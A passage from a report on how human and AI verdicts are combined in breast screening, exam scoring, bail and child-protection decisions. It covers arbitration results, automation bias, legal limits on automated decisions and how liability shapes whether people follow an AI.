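| Share of recalls with cancer, human arm | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Share of recalls with cancer, AI arm | 20.7% | 19.1% |

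Arbitrations more than doubled at centre 1 and rose by 22% at centre 2. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2 if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Their published counts suggest a smaller saving of about a third at each centre.

At centre 1, the extra arbitration came with a significant fall in the recall rate and a rise in specificity from 96.4% to 97.0%. This is probably because women skipped arbitration there if both readers agreed to recall them. Based on the published rates, the two human readers agreed to recall about 750 women, while the human and the AI agreed on only about 360. With the AI, more of the proposed recalls therefore went to arbitration, and the arbiters dismissed many of them. At centre 2, every proposed recall already went to arbitration, so replacing a reader with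 the AI made almost no difference.

Across both centres, the AI arm met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, with 49.2% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% in the human arm. Sensitivity is low because of the long follow-up. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, groups the cancers by when doctors found them. "Before" counts a cancer if either reader flagged the woman, and "after" counts it if arbitration led to a recall.

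| Cancers | Total | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, a difference of four women. Across all cancers, the AI arm's lead fell from 70 cancers (17%) to 9 (less than 3%), and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues had predicted gains of 17.7% to 20.2% for the same AI system, using a simulation that stopped before arbitration.

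The human arm also shows how unreliable arbitration is, even when the second reader is human. By definition, the original programme had recalled all 352 women in the first row. The new arbiters, who also had two human opinions to consider, chose not to recall 26 of them. They also recalled 21 women with later cancers whom the original programme had cleared, either at arbitration or after further tests. Some of this may come from working on old cases with nothing at stake, but two competent panels will evidently disagree about many of the same women.

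### The cancers that arbiters dismissed

The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. The original screen had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screen found 52.

Warren and colleagues checked whether the AI had marked the right place. They had a recorded location for 84 of the cancers:

- In 24 cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
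- In 20, it had marked the cancer and also at least one healthy area.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had marked only one of them correctly.
- In 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly at all.

The arbiters had little chance of deciding correctly in the last group, where the AI was arguably right only by luck. In the other groups, marks in the wrong place may have made the arbiters trust the AI less. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 such marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

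Earlier mammograms probably influenced the arbiters too. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, but for only about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. When earlier images were available, the arbiters reported that these had changed the decision in 66% of the overruled cases, compared with 60% overall. A slow-growing cancer can look much the same as it did three years ago, and the arbiters knew that the AI had not seen the older images. Of the 21 arbiters who answered a survey afterwards, twelve said the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed, and twelve said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, most of them harmless). Fifteen "somewhat trusted" it, and only two trusted it either very much or not at all.

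The arbiters also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whose cases reached them. So 96% of the 2,400 women they sent home against the AI's advice did not have cancer. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer, which seems acceptable for a programme that treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 40 false alarms. But a recall helps only if the clinic then finds the cancer. If it could find only the 48 cancers that the AI had at least partly located, there would be nearly 50 false alarms for each one found, too many for the same programme to justify recalling all the women.

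Arbitration is likely to discard whatever an AI adds, even when the arbiters are careful. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, found that its AI tended to be less accurate than radiologists on cancers found at screening and more accurate on interval cancers. Interval cancers are mostly ones that radiologists can't see or don't find suspicious, and arbitration asks more radiologists to look at the same images. They tend to miss what the first reader missed, so they are most likely to reject the findings that only the AI would flag.

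This can still be a reasonable way to run a service. The arbiters removed thousands of false alarms, and the programme needed far fewer readings than with two human readers, with no measurable loss of sensitivity. But a service run this way should not expect earlier diagnoses as well. Missing the 24 cancers that the AI clearly marked is harder to defend. They amount to about one in every 1,900 women, which would be around 1,100 women a year across the English programme if these centres are typical.

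ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial with two radiologists and an AI, gives stronger reason to think that arbiters undervalue the AI. Dembrower and colleagues broke down the consensus group's decisions by which of the three readers had flagged each woman.

| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
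| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

The group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI, yet it found twice as many cancers among the women the AI flagged. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the group recalled her more than half the time and almost never found cancer.

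Cancer could still be much rarer among the other 1,800 women flagged only by the AI, if the group recalled the most convincing cases. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers say the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust. They plan to count interval cancers among the women sent home. But the figures for radiologists' flags can be interpreted without follow-up, and they suggest that the group gave a colleague's suspicion too much weight.

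Warren and colleagues propose showing arbiters how confident the AI is in each flag and what kind of abnormality it has found. They also suggest reducing false marks, having the AI use earlier images, and telling readers which flags turned out to be cancer. Confidence is the easiest to add, because the system already calculates a score for every mark but doesn't display it. A service could also copy human and AI marks onto the same kind of diagram, so that arbiters can't tell which is which. Testing this would show directly how much the source of a flag matters, but nobody in these studies did so.

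### How exam boards handle a disagreement

Essay scoring has used a similar arrangement for longer. On the GRE, a graduate admissions test run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a person and a program called e-rater each score every essay from 0 to 6. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the original rule, known as check scoring. If the two scores are close, only the human score counts. Otherwise a second person reads the essay, and the result is the average of the two human scores. The test-preparation firm PowerScore reported in 2015 that a gap of more than half a point triggered the second reading, and that fewer than 5% of cases needed a third or fourth person.

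If the first person gives an essay 3, e-rater gives it 4.5 and the second person gives it 4, the writer gets 3.5. E-rater's score triggers the second human reading but doesn't count towards the final score. The system can therefore tolerate a badly calibrated program. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Attali, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) deliberately biased e-rater, as if it had been trained on weaker test-takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but agreement between final scores improved, probably because more essays got a second human reading.

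ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman later argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017) that the program's score should count directly, combined with the human score. According to the admissions adviser Inspira Advantage (2026), the GRE now averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree; otherwise, a second person reads the essay and only the human scores count. ETS's *Interpreting Your GRE® Scores* (2026) confirms that e-rater scores the essays but gives no rule for disagreements.

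The same company has gone further with TOEFL, its English test for non-native speakers. Traditionally, a person and an AI both scored every spoken and written response, according to *Possible change to TOEFL speaking scoring*, a post on the specialist blog TOEFL Resources. For the version introduced in January 2026, the *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025) describes AI scoring in which people score any response on which the AI lacks confidence, and certified raters regularly review a random sample. The manual also says that more than one rater scores each test-taker's responses, which leaves it unclear how many responses a person reads or hears. After an ETS event in Japan, TOEFL Resources reported the clearest hint so far that some responses would have no human rater.

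If so, human review is now triggered by the AI's own doubt instead of by a disagreement. That saves a lot of work, but it misses errors the AI is confident about. Such errors are a real possibility, since Claude Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in the routing experiments described earlier. The random sample will reveal them if they are common, but too late for most of the people affected.

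The manual's agreement figures look reassuring for writing and less so for speaking.

| | AI and the average of two people | One person and another |
|---|---|---|
| Writing (1,914 responses) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Speaking (1,521 responses) | 0.89 | 0.96 |

These are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. The columns are not quite comparable, because the average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's score and is easier to match. If the two raters' errors are independent, the AI's correlation with a single person would be about 0.83 for writing and 0.88 for speaking. The AI would then match a human rater almost as well as another human does on writing, but clearly less well on speaking.

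Exam boards have more reason than screening programmes to settle disagreements in favour of people. The right score for an essay is more or less the one that trained raters would agree on, so two human readings are by definition a better measure of it than the AI's score. Whether a woman has cancer doesn't depend on what radiologists think of her mammogram. Exam boards can also average two scores, while an arbiter in screening has to choose between recalling a woman and sending her home.

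### Alternatives to a human arbiter

One alternative is to have two people read every case and let the AI settle their disagreements. If each reader's verdict is fixed, this gives the same majority vote as having a second person settle disagreements between a human reader and the AI. But it takes two human readings for every case, so it mainly suits programmes that require two human readers anyway.

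The ScreenTrustCAD figures give an idea of how an AI arbiter would perform. The two radiologists disagreed about 2,490 women. The consensus group recalled 507 of them and found 70 cancers. An AI arbiter would have recalled the 632 whom it had flagged. It would have missed the nine cancers that a radiologist had flagged but it had not, but it would have recalled 388 women whom the group did not. If at least nine of those 388 (2.3%) had a cancer that the clinic could find, the AI would have matched the group on detection, with 125 more recalls and no discussions of split verdicts.

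An AI can also review recalls that people have already agreed on. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI to 2,257 examinations that had led to a recall after double reading and arbitration. The AI scored each suspicious area from 0 to 95, and the researchers dismissed only those that scored below 1. This would have spared around 600 women a false alarm, 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, but missed 17 cancers, lowering sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. That is about 36 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Letting the AI veto recalls in ScreenTrustCAD would have had a similar effect, with 605 false alarms avoided and 18 cancers missed. Few programmes would want to make that trade automatically, but such a score might help a human arbiter decide.

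Warren and colleagues also mention skipping arbitration when the AI is very confident and recalling the woman directly. This stops sceptical arbiters from dismissing the AI's strongest flags, and false alarms are relatively rare among the highest scores, as in the Norwegian data. However, radiologists would have caught many of the highest-scoring cancers too, and the flags that arbiters reject may have much lower scores. AuntMinnie shows two women from ScreenTrustCAD whose invasive cancers only the AI had flagged, one of which had already spread to a lymph node. Their scores were 73 and 54 out of 100, so direct recall at 90 or above would have helped neither woman. Two examples prove little, but Warren and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the scores of their 93 cancers where the AI was overruled.

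Early repeat screening is the closest a screening programme can come to a compromise when the AI and the arbiters disagree. In England, a woman whom arbiters clear normally waits three years for her next mammogram, even if the AI flagged her last one. A programme could instead invite her back after one year, or offer her another type of scan straight away. The London figures suggest that this would be fairly efficient. The arbiters overruled the AI on 2,400 women, or 5.3% of those in the study, and 80 of these women had an interval cancer or one found at the next screen. That is one in 30, compared with about one in 110 usually found at an English screen. A repeat mammogram would also show whether the suspicious area had grown, which arbiters say they rely on.

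The true yield would be lower than 80 cancers, because some would have caused symptoms before the year was up and others would still have been invisible. Thousands of healthy women would also spend a year worrying. But an extra mammogram is much less unpleasant than a needless biopsy. Although it needs its own trial, this option seems the most promising for flags that arbiters find unconvincing but can't rule out.

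To judge any of these options properly, a programme needs to know how many of the women whom arbiters cleared against the AI's advice have a cancer that a clinic could find now. Follow-up gives only part of the answer, because a cancer diagnosed two years later may not have been detectable at the time. It would be better to let arbiters decide as usual and then recall a random share of these women. If ScreenTrustCAD had recalled one in five of the 1,800 women whose AI flags were dismissed, and seven of those 360 had turned out to have cancer, the rate among all 1,800 would probably lie between 0.8% and 4%. That range is wide, but a programme that considers one missed cancer as bad as 40 false alarms could still use it to tell whether the arbiters were badly wrong.

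One objection is that two women with the same mammogram would get different treatment, as happens in any randomised trial. This is easier to accept here than as a permanent way of breaking ties, because the randomisation would stop once the question was answered. All the women would have gone home under the existing procedure, so those who are not picked lose nothing. Those who are picked face a visit that will probably turn out to be unnecessary, and they should be able to refuse it. Sending home a random share of the women whom arbiters wanted to recall would be far harder to justify.

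### Who may make the final decision

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how far a programme can hand these decisions to software. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions exist for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. They are narrower for health data, where a programme needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

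Having a person sign off on a decision is not always enough to avoid Article 22. European data-protection authorities expect that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. A radiologist who approves every recall the AI recommends without looking at the images would probably not satisfy the law.

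Ordinary parallel reading with human arbiters is legally safe, because at least one person who has examined the mammogram agrees with each outcome. Designs in which the AI alone dismisses low-scoring mammograms are the most open to legal challenge, since no person sees the images and a missed cancer clearly has a significant effect. Direct recall is less open to challenge if a person has already read the mammogram, but if that person wanted to send the woman home, the AI overrules them. Using an AI to arbitrate between two people falls in between. One of them always agrees with the outcome, but the AI decides whose opinion counts, and it is not clear how a court would treat that.

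The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Britain's version of Article 22 with provisions that allow more automated decisions, provided people can get an explanation, contest the result and obtain human intervention. It keeps stricter conditions for sensitive data, including health data, and defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of suspects. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule covers only this use, though people sometimes take it to be general, and EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum if two checks would be disproportionate. In this report's terms, it is a both-positive rule with three readers, since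 the software and both people have to agree on a match. That makes sense where a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest and a missed match is usually less serious. The Act as passed in 2024 applied this rule from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

The rest of Article 14 applies to mammography and essay-scoring systems when they count as high-risk. Software that evaluates students' learning generally does. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act does not require two people to read each mammogram or essay, or specify whose verdict should prevail in a disagreement.

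## How people change when the other reader is an AI

The formulas for combining two verdicts assume the human reader has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. That is reasonable as long as the reader never sees the AI's result, but many programmes show it. The reader's accuracy then depends on whether the AI is right, how much the reader trusts it and who will get the blame for a mistake.

### Second readers checking an AI or a colleague

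Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how second readers treat marks from an AI and from a radiologist. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each read mammograms from 220 women and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with a first reader's marks on the screen. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add new ones, and their decision was final. The researchers randomised whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether they told the second reader which. All the marks were plain boxes, so they looked alike.

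| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist as first reader | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Final decision after a radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI as first reader | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| Final decision after the AI | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that threshold it raised many more false alarms than they did. Second readers agreed with 92.8% of first readings by a radiologist but only 80.3% of those by the AI. They removed some of the AI's false alarms, but accuracy after the second reading was still lower when the AI had read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist had (85.0%). They also raised sensitivity by 6.4 points after a radiologist's reading but by only 1.6 after the AI's. Dealing with so many false alarms may have left them less attention for cancers that the AI had missed, though this can't be confirmed from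 the study.

When the researchers held constant whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that second readers scrutinise an AI more closely. But the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to recognise, and randomising who read first couldn't rule that out. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

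Second readers who knew the source of the marks corrected the first reader in 19.1% of readings (84 of 440), compared with 13.6% (60 of 440) when they didn't know. The paper sometimes describes the difference as the effect of knowing that the first reader was an AI, and sometimes as the effect of knowing whether it was a human or an AI, so it is hard to say how much distrust of AI contributed.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, but no correct marks from a radiologist. They knew in only seven of these cases that the mark came from an AI, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to be the main explanation. The AI's marks may have been less convincing, because they were imprecise or appeared alongside false ones. Many of the cancers that the London arbiters dismissed had also been marked in this way.

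In this sample, 85 of the 220 women had cancer, compared with about one in 100 in ordinary screening. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rarer. Readers in a real programme might therefore search less thoroughly and dismiss marks more readily. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. At a realistic prevalence, their decisions would have led to the recall of 208 of every 1,000 women when the AI read first and 168 when a radiologist did, several times the English rate of 41. The comparison between the AI and a radiologist as first reader is more trustworthy than these rates because both had the same mix of cases.

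### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had written but the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

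| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that these figures don't apply directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without the system.

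Taib, Partridge and colleagues made that comparison with a real AI in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with the AI's marks. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed they also looked around these images slightly less (0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47). That change seems too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

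False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a case from one of these healthy women. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did so after seeing AI marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers despite the marks.

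In the running example, an independent human catches 12 of the 15 cancers that the AI misses, so the either-positive rule finds 97. If seeing the AI's result reduced the human's catch by the same proportion as in this experiment, the human would catch only about 7 of the 15, and the pair would find about 92. The shared errors in the earlier example caused almost the same loss. An institution can therefore create shared errors just by showing one reader the other's result.

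This doesn't mean that marks do harm overall, because Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, and their readers had little experience of using AI, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. In another eye-tracking study, described by RSNA (2025), AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and directed more of their attention to suspicious areas. Marks probably help readers detect the cancers they point to but make readers more likely to miss the rest, so the overall effect depends on how many the AI finds. If it finds 85%, its marks have to raise readers' detection of those cancers by at least 5.6 percentage points to offset a 32-point fall on the rest.

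Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its false reassurance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. The experienced NHS readers also resisted false alarms, but they were swayed when the AI left out a mark it should have made.

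A correct reading doesn't always lead to a correct decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists some wrong estimates of cancer risk in a 2026 simulation. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate. These changes would not show up in a study that scored only the category.

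### Under-using good advice

People can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the chance of disease from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether they saw an AI's estimate and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of human and AI would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

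Seeing the AI's estimate moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to it but didn't improve their average accuracy, because the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. Seeing the estimate helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the AI was uncertain, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that the disease was absent. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

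Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone would still leave them better off than having no AI, because they would be using some of its good advice. The harm comes from treating the two estimates as independent, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

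People can underweight advice and still overreact to it. Suppose an AI result should multiply the odds of disease by 4 for someone who knows nothing else, but only by 1.5 for someone who has already read the X-ray. A radiologist who has read the X-ray and underweights the result might multiply the odds by 2. That is less than the result would justify on its own, but still too much, because the radiologist has already counted most of the same evidence.

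Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. But their experiment used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the ground truth, so it may have counted some correct answers as errors.

A more modest solution is to tell radiologists when to ignore the AI. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display, presented at the 2026 RSNA meeting, that sorts AI results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with the display, 73.3% with a standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and AUC didn't change significantly.

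The result is plausible because the display targets the cases in which Agarwal and colleagues found that advice did harm. But a rise of more than 30 points in sensitivity should normally raise the AUC too, unless readers also flagged more women without cancer. The study may have been too small to detect either change. The sample must also have contained many cancers, because only 66.4% of the women whom unaided readers cleared were healthy, compared with more than 99% in ordinary screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says that the display needs to be tested in larger studies with more varied screening populations.

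### Bail judges who override an algorithm

In the experiments above, nobody's treatment depended on the answer, but bail judges make real decisions and can overrule the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. A risk tool scored each defendant's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

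A simple comparison of how many released defendants got into trouble would be unfair, because a lenient judge releases riskier people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because of a general preference for leniency would match it in this test. To beat it, a judge has to be better at picking out which defendants will cause trouble. (Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated this from differences between judges who received similar cases almost at random.)

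On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10%, only about six judges, beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cautions that this sample is small.

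The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't consider. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The other judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

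These results don't show that judges should accept every recommendation to detain. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed early data from the first randomised trial of such a tool, suggested that its recommendations might be harsher than necessary. Angelova and colleagues tested how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk, not where the threshold should be set. If a city finds the tool too harsh, raising the threshold for everyone would probably work better than leaving each judge to pick the exceptions.

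### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) took a more favourable view of overrides in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked a call for mandatory investigation if it estimated a high enough risk that the child would have to leave home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close such a case.

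The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most were the same or close. But among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

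Staff responded less consistently to scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls marked mandatory.

The workers could have produced these results without noticing any fault. Somebody who ignored the score and judged each call from the records would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. But staff didn't ignore the tool completely. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory mark, and afterwards 71%.

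This finding is compatible with the one about bail because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared staff with a faulty score, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working one. A call worker can recognise that a high-risk family's score is too low without being better at predicting risk than the correct score, and the child-protection study doesn't test whether staff are better.

The two groups also had different information. Call workers could hear the allegation and look up the original records, including the history the faulty calculation had left out. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so they knew how to use those records. Bail judges generally decided from a short written report before the hearing, and much of it covered the same facts the algorithm had used. People are most useful as a check when they have information the algorithm lacks or has got wrong.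 An institution that wants staff to provide this check should give them the original records and time to read them, but shouldn't assume that staff who can catch a fault will also improve on a working score.

### Who gets the blame

Whether people follow an AI also depends on what happens to them if they are wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The versions differed in whether an AI had also missed the problem or flagged it, and in whether the jurors learned the AI's error rates.

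According to 2 Minute Medicine, participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. If the AI had also missed it, they were no more lenient toward the radiologist than if there had been no AI. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to side with the patient.

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to recall every woman whom the AI flags, but no matching reason to drop a recall that the AI doesn't support. A radiologist who acted this way would end up applying the either-positive rule under any arrangement. In the running example, that rule produces more than twice as many false alarms as the human alone. The radiologist would be responding sensibly to how jurors behave, but jurors see only the rare cases that went wrong. They would also need to hear figures like the one from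 the London arbitration study, in which 96% of the women sent home against the AI's advice didn't have cancer.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a second experiment, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. AJMC notes that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality too.

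American jurors seem to treat advice about treatment similarly. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that jurors blame doctors more for rejecting an AI's advice, contrary to what many legal scholars had expected.

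An algorithm's recommendation can protect bail judges from public blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions made with and without recommendations. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

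Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists extra incentives for accuracy, but these had no significant effect. This suggests that the radiologists were already trying to be accurate and didn't know how to combine their own estimates with the AI's.

### Do the remedies work?

An institution can stop an AI from influencing a person's first verdict by hiding the AI's result until that verdict is recorded. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest protection against anchoring on another reader's answer. But the same mistakes can return if the person then sees the AI's result and can change their mind. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis first in all seven of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, yet in four of them the final decision was still less accurate than the AI. In one part of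 the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also had radiologists judge every case without the AI before judging it again with the AI, and found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality.

Recording a verdict first therefore helps mainly if that verdict still affects the decision. Working alone, the NHS readers recalled a median of 71% of the cancers the AI missed. Letting readers revise their verdicts would have lost nearly half of these detections before anyone else looked, whereas keeping the verdicts and sending every disagreement with the AI to arbitration would at least have given arbiters a chance to confirm them. The original verdict should stay on file, and if it disagrees with the AI, it should trigger arbitration even if the reader later changes it.

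Another remedy is to hide the source of a verdict, but the evidence for it is worse. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, plain boxes hid the source from second readers, as identical diagrams might for arbiters. Hiding the source led to fewer corrections, and the odds of a correct final decision were about 1.4 times as high when second readers knew it. Readers also dismissed almost as many correct AI marks when the source was hidden as when they knew it. Arbiters might behave differently, but a programme should test that before hiding the source from them.

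Short training doesn't seem to be enough to teach people when to trust an AI, even when it includes feedback on outcomes. The London arbiters saw the true outcomes of their 100 training cases, and they still dismissed cancers that the AI had clearly marked. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 examples of the AI's output and tested their understanding of the instructions, but the radiologists still combined the estimates badly. Brief experience can even mislead people, as it did when Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions.

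The bail judges do hear about some failures, but the weaker ones reacted to a single violent case by detaining people who posed little risk. Feedback should therefore cover many cases. A screening service could regularly tell each reader how many AI flags they had dismissed, how many of those flags turned out to be cancer, and how many cancers they had found that the AI had missed. Without such feedback, readers may not notice changes in the AI's performance. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists might overlook a change after a software update.

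None of these experiments gave people that kind of running record, so its effect is still unknown. A proper test would take years in breast screening, but tuberculosis programmes could run one much sooner by sending a random sample of people with disputed X-rays for sputum tests and telling readers the results.

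## Judging the system when outcomes arrive years later

A breast screening service usually knows within about three months which of the women it recalled have cancer. The service takes years to find out about the women it sent home, and it never finds out about some of them. An AI's measured accuracy therefore depends on how long researchers wait before they count the cancers.

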